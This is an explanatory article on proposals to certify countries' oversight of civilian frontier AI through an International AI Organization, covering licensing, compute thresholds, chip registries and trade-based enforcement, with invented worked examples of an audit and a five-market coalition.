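# Certifying Countries to Govern Civilian AI: Proposals, Enforcement and Alternatives

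## What certifying a country's AI oversight would mean

Jurisdictional certification is a proposal for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) across national borders. An international body would examine how well a state oversees the companies that develop AI on its territory, and certify the state if its laws and regulator met an agreed standard. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the idea in detail. As of December 2026, no such body exists.

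The proposals mainly address frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities are great enough to put public safety at risk. Civilian AI is all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes.

### Built in a few countries, used in most

Private companies develop nearly all leading models. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, and no other place in the comparison had more than one. The list is hand-picked, so these counts show a general pattern rather than a complete tally.

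The hardware is at least as concentrated. In its data collection *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

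Use has spread much further. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%, while the United States, which has produced more notable models than any other country, ranked twenty-first, at 31.3%. Many users therefore live under governments with no direct authority over the company whose model they use.

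### Why national rules may fall short

Harm from AI can cross borders. People reach many models over the internet, so a fraudster in one country can use a model from a second to write deceptive emails to victims in a third. Trager and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which someone uses AI to design a biological or chemical agent and releases it far away. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that a state may fail to manage the risks even inside its own territory, because it cannot control what other states let their developers do.

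Models are also easy to copy. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running one takes far less, so many more people could use a stolen model than could build one. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes theft unnecessary. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, and no regulator can recall them. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among notable models of 2025, after remote access to models on the developer's own machines.

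Because AI models are easy to copy, Trager and colleagues conclude that oversight has to begin before and during training, wherever training happens. That seems right, but ease of copying is also a problem for any scheme that relies on good oversight in the country of origin, since that oversight does little about a copy already running somewhere else.

Another worry is that states will compete by keeping their rules weak. If a government believes that lax regulation gives its companies an edge, others may feel pressure to follow, which could lead to a race to the bottom. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites official policies in the United States and China that put innovation ahead of governance. Both are good evidence that the motive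 exists but weaker evidence of a race, because a government can favour innovation for reasons unrelated to other countries' rules.

Companies have their own reasons to want common rules. Adapting a product to each country's law costs money, and a company under strict rules would like its foreign competitors to face the same ones. Trager and colleagues also point to the nuclear industry, where the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged nuclear power's reputation far beyond the countries where they happened. A careless AI developer could likewise hurt the reputation of careful developers in other countries.

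Certifying countries does not require identical laws everywhere. Societies disagree about privacy, for example, and Trager and colleagues want international agreement only on a minimum, starting with threats to public safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places outside the leading AI powers and finds that almost all of them address the same four functions, in similar terms, and draw on the same few international texts. They differ in nearly everything else. A quarter of their legal instruments apply to a single sector such as finance, where a supervisor has power only over licensed institutions. An international examiner would probably find it easy to get these governments to agree on topics, but much harder to judge whether such different laws and institutions achieve the same results.

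### The aircraft, the airline and the aviation authority

Trager and colleagues divide any international regime for civilian AI into three parts: standards, which set out what developers or states must do; monitoring, which establishes whether they do it; and enforcement, which penalizes them if they don't. A regime can have one part without the others. Many international bodies issue standards, for example, without anyone monitoring compliance.

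Civil aviation has all three. For an ordinary international flight, the aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness, the airline needs permission to operate from its home country's aviation authority, and someone has to check whether that authority is competent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for national authorities, audits them and publishes the results. It does not license pilots or ban airlines, and leaves enforcement to states. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. Later sections examine the evidence on whether such audits have made flying safer.

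Each approval has a counterpart in AI. Certifying a model would mean testing it, for instance to see whether it gives usable instructions for a terrorist attack. Certifying a company would mean examining how well it protects its models from theft, what safety procedures it follows and whether it has kept to the rules before. To certify a state, an international body would assess the government that supervises both. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the scheme, that a state could fail either because its regulations are too lax or because it does not enforce them.

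The choice matters because the three kinds of certificate can give different results. A competent aviation authority will occasionally approve an unsafe aircraft, and a certified state could likewise be home to a dangerous model. Conversely, a careful developer in an uncertified state would lose access to foreign markets. The advantage of certifying states is that foreign inspectors don't need to enter the laboratories, where the commercially and militarily sensitive knowledge is.

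*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that a few private firms make the decisions that matter most (what to build, how fast, with what safeguards), and that state authority "no longer maps neatly" onto such power. This is a reason to doubt that the state is still the right thing to examine, especially if examiners only review statutes. But governments remain the only bodies that can legally compel a company to do anything, so the objection is weaker if examiners also test thoroughly whether a regulator can in practice stop a company from releasing a model.

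### Terms from regulation and from computing

A regulator can act before harm, through licensing, or after it, through liability. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without prior permission, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw. Liability holds a company legally responsible for harm it has caused or duties it has broken, usually by making it pay. Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to adopt a mix of the two. They also warned that existing American law leaves gaps, because people harmed by AI may struggle to show that they have the right to sue.

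Conformity assessment is the testing or auditing that shows whether a product or company meets a standard. Private firms often do this work, and accreditation is the process by which another body checks and approves them. In forestry, for example, more than forty organizations certify timber businesses against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single accreditation body oversees them all.

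Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's certificates or test results instead of repeating the work. China's aviation law, for example, treats foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences as valid if the foreign requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, goes further by forbidding duplicate testing in its own system, so that no country can use extra tests as a political weapon.

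Compute is the computing power that goes into making or running a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Several proposals would apply rules only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would reach that total in about eleven and a half days.

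Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and because compute depends on physical chips, which, unlike algorithms and data, only one party can hold at a time. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so the models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Ho and colleagues noted that by mid-2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were using such controls to block sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The controls are practicable because production is concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

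### From a discussion forum to a certificate

The idea of an international AI organization predates the current generation of models. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), the lawyer Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith called for an "International Artificial Intelligence Organization", as they had in a preliminary version of the paper. They wanted governments to start coordinating before national policies became entrenched and incompatible.

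Much of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's argument concerns how formal the body should be. International lawyers distinguish hard law, which is binding, precise and subject to a third party's interpretation, from soft law, which relaxes at least one of those features. Erdélyi and Goldsmith weighed six trade-offs between hard and soft law, and leaned towards hard law on some. They expected violations to be difficult to detect and incentives to cheat to be strong, and thought powerful oversight would probably be indispensable in the long run. But they saw no prospect of states agreeing to it soon, so their organization would begin informally, in a neutral country, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. They also conceded that an existing body might do the job as well as a new one.

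Ho and colleagues returned to the question in July 2023, when ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda of most governments. They compared four possible institutions: a commission to establish scientific consensus, modelled on the UN's climate panel; a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance; a partnership to spread access to advanced AI; and a joint project for safety research. They described several ways the governance organization could monitor states, from least to most intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could check whether states adopt good regulations, and sometimes whether they enforce them, as bodies like ICAO do. Or international inspectors could visit data centres, somewhat as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

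In the same paper, Ho and colleagues ask why any state would join. As one of several possible incentives, they suggest in a single sentence that states might restrict AI imports from countries the organization has not certified, much as some already bar flights from countries that fall short of ICAO standards.

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* developed that sentence into a full proposal. Three of its twelve authors, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie, had also worked on the July paper. Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), nearly the same name that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had chosen for a body with a different function. The IAIO would certify states, and access to markets would depend on the result. Trager and colleagues thought that a few large markets could begin and that trade would draw in the rest, whereas Erdélyi and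 Goldsmith had hoped that flexible cooperation would gradually bring governments together. Both 2023 papers had co-authors employed by AI companies (Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July, Microsoft in August), who had technical knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

### Four positions

Supporters of jurisdictional certification want an international body to judge each state's oversight of AI, and want trade in AI to depend on the result. Others would certify models and companies directly, so that a developer's standing depended on its own products and conduct rather than on its government's oversight. A third group wants a treaty whose members accept inspection by an international body, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as possible models. Advocates of export controls want a group of allied states to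 withhold advanced chips and other inputs from countries they do not trust, without waiting for worldwide agreement.

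## The proposal to certify countries through an International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues assume that the states with leading AI industries will regulate AI at home first, and that an international body can build on what those regulators learn. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and check whether states meet them, but it would not write national laws or punish companies.

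### From minimum standards to a certificate

Governments would first have to agree on the standards. Trager and colleagues want regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups to help work them out, and suggest a global summit to launch talks on the organization's structure. Those talks should take no more than six months. For comparison, the 52 governments that founded ICAO, the UN aviation agency, negotiated for about a month in 1944. The certificate would get its force from each member's own trade laws, so no state would need to hand over powers by treaty.

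The six months cover only the structure, and the standards themselves could take much longer. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a company that follows officially recognized standards counts as complying with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, describes the delays in producing these standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models, the kind the IAIO would mainly address. It points developers to a code of practice instead. If a single bloc with binding law and common institutions takes this long, the IAIO would probably have to begin with a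 code of practice too.

Meanwhile, states would set up regulators. The most experienced agencies would share what they had learned, lend experts and help other governments create similar agencies. Trager and colleagues lean towards one central agency in each country, partly because a legislature would otherwise have to write separate rules for every use of AI.

The IAIO would then audit each state to check whether its laws contain the agreed standards and whether it can reliably enforce them. The enforcement check is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. FATF assessors review a country's laws and also judge how far it achieves eleven defined outcomes. For AI, one such outcome might be that no company trains a frontier model without the regulator's knowledge.

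The European Union shows why auditors would need to look at both a regulator's legal powers and its staffing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers are strong on paper, but the unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) expected tens of models to come under the strictest rules within months. With forty such models, the unit would have fewer than one person for each. That might be enough if most models need only a light check, but an auditor would have to find out whether it is.

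The IAIO would certify states that passed the audit and offer help to those that failed, much as ICAO does. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff there, other countries donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved a significant safety concern. Trager and colleagues require states to maintain full compliance, which implies repeat audits, but they do not say how often these would happen, and they provide for neither partial certificates nor appeals. These details would matter to a government whose AI trade depended on the result.

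### Licences for models, companies and data centres

States could choose how to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues sketch one set of national rules that would meet them, based on separate licences for models, companies and data centres.

A developer would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Before building the system, the developer would apply by submitting a model card (a summary of the training procedure and data) and naming the hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside tester would assess the model's risks to society. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the training ran on the named hardware. After release, the regulator could still order security measures to stop the model's weights from being copied or exported and to prevent forbidden kinds of fine-tuning (further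 training that changes how a model behaves).

The company would need its own licence if it trained models above a compute threshold, which the proposal does not specify. To get one, it would have to show that its systems are secure, that it follows official guidance on sharing models and that it has complied with the rules in the past.

Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, and the companies that run them, would also need licences. Operators would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects, account for every advanced chip they buy from manufacturers, and protect the models on their machines from attack. They would also have to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and could lose its licence.

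Enforcement probably depends mostly on the data-centre licence, because a developer that avoids getting a licence still needs somewhere to train, and an operator with many other customers has a lot to lose by helping it. The example figures are also consistent with each other. A thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, so even the smallest licensed data centre could train a model that needs a licence.

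Developers could evade the rules by splitting one training run among several data centres with fewer than 1,000 chips each. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could measure a centre's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and consider how close together the chips are and how fast the connections between them are.

Trager and colleagues want liability to supplement the licences. They propose new statutes that penalize companies for breaking standards of responsible development and release, to fill the gaps they see in American private lawsuits and consumer protection law. The penalties would give a licensed company a reason to stay careful after the regulator had approved its model. They would be a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

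American law has not developed as anticipated in the proposal. California's frontier AI statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and creates a state oversight office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Neither state requires companies to ask permission before training a model. The European Union comes closer to licensing because the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

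Governments could easily agree on a standard at the level of California's disclosure rules, but a regulator could then pass the IAIO's audit without any power to stop a dangerous training run. If the standard instead required licences, California's law would fall short of it. Trager and colleagues expected licensing "or a close substitute", and a power to block release might count as a substitute, but it would not prevent the theft of a finished model before release.

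### Help for states without a regulator

Large industrial states can presumably build capable regulators, but smaller or poorer ones may not be able to. Trager and colleagues therefore add an optional service: the IAIO would monitor companies directly if the state where they operate requested it. IAIO staff would do the technical work, while the government would keep the power to punish companies. The state would save the cost of building an agency, updating it whenever the standards changed and protecting the sensitive data it held.

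Monitoring by outsiders may also be more convincing to other states. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who observed that people trust a lift more when a lift company has inspected it than when the building's owner has. The IAIO would still refuse a certificate if the state did nothing after IAIO staff reported a violation, because full compliance requires a credible link between the monitoring and the state's own penalties.

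The service creates a conflict of interest because the IAIO would certify states based partly on its own monitoring, and it might be reluctant to find fault with that monitoring. Trager and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving monitoring and certification to different organs, though both would answer to the same board. Forestry certification keeps the two jobs further apart by using a separate accreditation body.

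Another option is a registry of AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and the IAIO would record where it was and who owned it, somewhat as the IAEA helps track nuclear material. Auditors could then compare a state's account of its data centres with the number of chips its companies had bought. The registry would record who has computing power but not how they use it, so it would supplement the data-centre reports.

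### How one application might go

Suppose a mid-sized state called Marovia has one AI developer and two data centres, one with 4,000 chips and the other with 1,500. The developer plans to train a model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Marovian parliament copies all three licences into national law, assigns their enforcement to a new four-person office in the economics ministry, and applies for a certificate.

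The statutes pass the audit, but the office fails it. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the larger data centre can finish the planned training run in about nine days, while the office takes a month to answer an application. None of its four officials could confirm which machines the developer had used. No one has compared the data centres' accounts with the chip registry, which shows that manufacturers delivered 2,100 chips to the smaller centre, 600 more than it declared. The IAIO withholds the certificate and sends Marovia a list of these faults.

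Marovia could hire engineers, but they are scarce and expensive, so it asks for the monitoring service. IAIO staff now read the developer's applications and both data centres' records. They trace the 600 missing chips to an annex, where the operator has been renting them to an unlicensed foreign company. They report this to the ministry, which fines the operator and makes it cut off the customer. When the IAIO audits Marovia again, it finds adequate laws, competent monitoring and a government that acts on the monitors' reports, so it issues the certificate.

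If the ministry had ignored the report, the IAIO could only have refused to certify Marovia. It could not itself have fined the operator or switched off any chips. The refusal would have mattered to Marovia only as much as access to foreign AI markets did.

### Who would control the organization

Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAIO should be a UN agency like ICAO, even though a UN agency would have the broadest claim to legitimacy. The permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on much of nuclear and aviation policy (none of them wants more states to have nuclear weapons, for example), but their interests differ more on AI.

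The proposal includes two alternative forms for the IAIO. It could be an independent non-profit organization like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's domain name system. Governments set up ICANN's work without a treaty, and private bodies of this sort can often act quickly, but critics, including governments that want more influence, complain that ICANN lacks legitimate oversight. The IAIO could also be a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board includes states, companies and non-governmental organizations. Either form would need a broadly representative board to win acceptance around the world.

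States with strong AI industries may refuse to join an organization that can outvote them. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the IAEA, which guarantees board seats to the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. The list can change as other states catch up. Votes weighted by national income, permanent seats and decisions by consensus would also give powerful states more say, while seats for states without a frontier AI industry would limit the powerful states' dominance. The Forest Stewardship Council goes further to limit dominance and gives its environmental, social and economic members equal voting power, partly to keep industry from taking control.

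The IAEA rule would fit AI poorly at present. Only three countries had more than one notable model in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, so a board that reserved ten seats for the most advanced states would have to fill most of them based on slight differences between countries. Three or four reserved seats would match the industry better but would look much more like a privilege. The states on the board would also oversee the staff who audit them. Trager and colleagues propose that the board elect staff for limited terms, with quotas for regional balance. The quotas could make the staff more representative, but staff elected by the board might be less willing to fail a powerful member.

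### Thresholds that go out of date

The example of 10²⁴ FLOP dates from 2023. By 2026, rules in force or about to take effect used other figures:

| Rule | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | The model generally counts as a general-purpose model |
| 2023 proposal for the IAIO | 10²⁴ FLOP (example) | The developer needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
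| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |

A licence requirement starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore cover models trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties, and a hundredth of California's threshold. A threshold this low would create a lot of work, because every model that reached it would need an application, a risk assessment and a decision. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, from July 2025, cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models that meet the EU's lowest threshold and another 126 that might, though fewer would reach 10²⁴.

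But as developers learn to train capable models with less computation, a higher threshold would let through models that can do real harm. The thresholds for the licences would also no longer match. A thousand chips at the speed assumed above would take more than three years to reach the American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators using that figure might therefore want to license only much larger data centres, or keep the 1,000-chip limit only to catch developers who split their training.

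Trager and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They offered the number as an illustration and noted that regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. Regulators could estimate how much efficiency has improved by comparing the compute used for each model with its scores on standard tests, without learning any company's secret methods.

The EU's experience shows that a threshold can go unchanged even when it is known to be out of date. The European Commission's *Article 51* obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed in 2025 for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi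 also found that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission can change this number by itself, so an international board whose members disagreed about the threshold might well take longer.

A better defence of compute thresholds is that regulators need not rely on them alone. In the EU, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can try to rebut this presumption with evidence of what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A badly set threshold then causes delay and paperwork but does not settle which models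 the strictest rules cover. The disadvantage is that someone has to test the borderline models, and small regulators lack the staff to do it.

California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The statute also counts fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's total training compute. The IAIO would need a similar counting rule as much as a compute threshold, because if one state counted later training and another did not, the same model could need a licence in only one of them. It would seem sensible for the IAIO to include the counting method, the date of the next review and the grounds for exceptions in its standard, and to treat the threshold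 as temporary.

### Where civilian AI ends

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal for three reasons: governments were already discussing civilian rules, arms control tends to be slow and often fails, and private companies were doing most of the leading work. They estimate that in 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence the military indirectly, since armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers.

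But the proposal distinguishes civilian from military AI in two different ways. It defines civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, so whether a system counts as civilian depends mainly on who builds it. Elsewhere, Trager and colleagues write that the distinction rests on "the application context of the technology", meaning what people use it for.

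The two tests can classify a general-purpose model differently. In 2026 the press reported military use of Claude, a general-purpose model from the private American company Anthropic. If the test is who built the model, Claude is civilian AI whoever uses it, and the American regulator's oversight of Anthropic would count towards certification. If the test is how the model is used, Claude is civilian when an accountant uses it and military when an army does, even if both run identical weights. An IAIO auditor who asked about the army's version might then be told that it was outside the organization's remit.

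A developer applies for a model licence before training, when nobody can list all the future users, so the regulator can't yet firmly decide whether the model is civilian if the test is based on use. Basing the test on who builds the model would solve this problem, but governments could evade that test in a different way, by putting a company's project under their direct authority and so removing it from the scheme.

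Existing laws mostly distinguish military from civilian AI by how it is used. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, from the Act's preamble, adds that this holds whether a public or a private body is involved. Because of the word "exclusively", a model with many civilian customers would seem to remain covered by the Act even if an army also used it. However, Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which the Act exempts, is hard to separate in practice from public security. California's law instead excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as AGORA's copy shows, so developers there must comply with the law but need not assess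 risks from that activity.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds exemptions of this kind across its sample. It also notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government has secret rules or none. That would seriously hinder an auditor judging whether a state controls the AI on its territory.

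The simplest repair would be to treat a model as civilian if a private company trains it or if it has any civilian users. The company would need licences, the regulator would examine the model before release, and the exemption would cover only what armed forces later did with their own copies. Models that a state builds in secret for its own forces would remain exempt, as Trager and colleagues intended. The chip registry would still be hard to apply, because civilian and military projects use the same kinds of chips. If auditors found several thousand chips that no data centre had declared, a government could say the chips were used for secret military work, and the IAIO would have no right to check.

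## How trade restrictions would enforce certification

The IAIO could not punish anyone itself, so other governments would have to penalize states that fail an audit. Trager and colleagues propose that certified states keep out AI products from uncertified states and stop selling those states the chips, models and other inputs that advanced AI needs.

### Closing the market and cutting off supplies

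Under the import restrictions, a certified state would allow the sale of an AI product only if every country in the product's supply chain held a certificate. How much trade this affects depends on what counts as an AI product, which the proposal does not define consistently. A narrow ban would block a chatbot trained in an uncertified state. But Trager and colleagues also suggest that members require certified training for "any AI involved in product development", which could block a car part if an engineer had used that chatbot to design it.

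A ban on AI products alone would have very little effect on most governments, because they have no frontier AI to sell. Extending it to goods designed with AI would threaten almost every exporter of manufactured goods, but to enforce it, customs officers would have to find out which software a foreign designer had used.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, compares the import ban to the EU AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. The penalty is similar, but the EU examines the product, not its country of origin.

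Members would make certification a condition for exporting AI inputs, models and products. Trager and colleagues would borrow from the existing groups that control exports related to missiles and to nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons. Governments in these groups tell each other which exports are sensitive and how they decide on licences. They also follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot go to another. The groups already deal with goods that have many innocent uses, such as certain chemicals and laboratory equipment, and AI chips would pose the same difficulty.

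Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. A country that expects its rivals to refuse it chips anyway would therefore gain little access to chips by being certified.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) emphasizes import restrictions more. It argues that chip controls work only temporarily because algorithms keep improving, and it proposes that a coalition of democracies close its markets to uncertified AI services. That seems right about the long run, but an import ban wouldn't stop a state from building dangerous AI for its own use. Export restrictions could at least slow that state down.

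Trager expects much of the pressure to come from companies. In an interview published in August 2023, Future of Life Institute's *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies*, he says that firms shut out of foreign markets would press their own governments to adopt the standards. He sees the same effect when the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, puts a country on one of its public lists, because banks there face higher costs and lobby to get the country removed. The interviewer gives the example of Denmark, whose AI companies would lose sales abroad if it refused to join and might then support rules they would otherwise oppose. In a country without AI companies, businesses that rely on imported models might lobby instead.

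### Voluntary and compulsory bans

Harack (2024), a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes a basic version of this enforcement from a strong one in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. In the basic version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. The full proposal treats the strong version as an option and would give states some lead time. Trager and colleagues go further in their short summary, which lists the import ban among the standards and the export ban as a possible addition.

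The basic version encourages free-riding. When a government bans uncertified AI, its own businesses lose suppliers and the targeted country may retaliate. But every country benefits from the safer AI that results, whether or not it imposed a ban. Each government would therefore rather let others impose the bans. Many international agreements are weakly enforced for this reason.

In the strong version, a member that dropped its ban would no longer meet the standard. It would lose its certificate, and all the other members would have to restrict trade with it. The only safe way to avoid enforcing the rules would be to persuade the other members to change them. Trager and colleagues therefore say that the strong version reverses the usual collective-action problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcement rather than to achieve it.

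The argument is stronger for members' laws, which auditors can read, than for what officials do from day to day. Members could each quietly let some uncertified services through without consulting one another, and the IAIO would have to catch each member separately. Its auditors would need to test whether a state can and does act against foreign providers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI governance, contains some suitable criteria, such as whether a country has issued rulings or administrative decisions on foreign AI providers since 2024, and whether its compliance reviews or market-access rules cover AI services from abroad.

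Governments have accepted compulsory trade restrictions before. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, discusses three environmental agreements that require members to restrict trade with non-members: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Each restricts trade only in the goods it covers, which are much easier to list than products made with AI.

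Trager and colleagues concede that the strong version would take more political will to launch, but they think politicians could more credibly present it to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem.

### An invented example with five markets

Suppose five countries make up the whole world market for AI. A has 30% of it, B 25%, C 20%, D 15% and E 10%. A and B establish the IAIO and adopt the strong version. The others dislike the standards but want to keep their customers and suppliers, so each joins, and stays, only if the other members together hold a large enough share of the market. C requires 40%, D 60% and E 80%. The figures are invented.

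| Event | Country deciding | Share it requires | Share held by the other members | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B found the IAIO | C | 40% | 55% | Joins |
| | D | 60% | 75% | Joins |
| | E | 80% | 90% | Joins |
| A later leaves | E | 80% | 60% | Leaves |
| | D | 60% | 45% | Leaves |
| | C | 40% | 25% | Leaves |

If A and B start the agreement together, everyone joins. If B starts alone, its 25% is too little for C, which stays out, and so do D and E. A could not start alone either, because its 30% is still too little for C. The same countries with the same preferences can end up with a universal agreement or with none, depending on who starts.

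A and B may each hesitate to close their market first, because doing so would achieve nothing if no other country followed. To avoid this, they could agree that the bans take effect only once members hold, say, 55% of the market. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) found in a theoretical model that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the agreement included a minimum participation clause of this kind. When the threat works, members don't have to restrict trade.

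Economic models of climate agreements also suggest that penalties can hold a large group together. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that without penalties for outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, while small trade penalties could produce a large, stable coalition. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* models such a club founded by the EU alone, by the EU and the United States, or by both with China. Every country ends up complying in all three cases, but the club achieves 33% to 68% of the ideal emissions reduction, depending on who founds it.

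This suggests that a small group of founders might still attract others by setting a lighter standard. In the invented example, that might lower C's requirement from 40% to 25%, and B alone could then bring in C. D would stay out unless its requirement fell to 45%.

Founding countries have to weigh the size of their combined market against how easily they can agree. Trager and colleagues think that a small founding group could encourage a wider agreement by showing that the founders have an alternative to one. Ho and colleagues agree that like-minded countries would reach decisions more easily, but warn that they may have more trouble enlisting other countries later.

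### When a large member leaves

A's departure ends the agreement in the example, even though the remaining members begin with 70% of the market. C would have stayed if only A had left, because B, D and E would still have given it 50% of the market, but it leaves after E and D do. B's departure would also end the agreement, but losing a smaller member would do much less damage. If E left, the other four would stay, and if D left, only E would follow.

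The threat of exclusion is also a weaker deterrent for A if other countries leave after it. Countries with 70% of the market must ban A's products at first, but E, D and C are no longer obliged to keep their bans once they leave, so A may end up shut out of only B's 25%. If A foresees this, it has much less reason to stay.

Trager and colleagues themselves warn of such a cascade. They write that a key state's exit could reduce the strong version to the basic one, "if it survived at all", and that the departure of a few key markets might be enough. The example is harsher than their warning because its countries can only join or leave, whereas real countries might keep some restrictions voluntarily. Real exits would also be slower, because a ban written into law normally remains until the legislature repeals it. This delay might leave time to negotiate A's return, which is a practical advantage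 of the strong version.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that every ban works completely. If A and B blocked only 70% of the trade they were supposed to, C would lose 38.5% of the market by staying out, instead of 55%, and would not join. A and B would have to block about 73% of this trade for C to join. Members would then have to block 80% for D to follow, and 89% for E.

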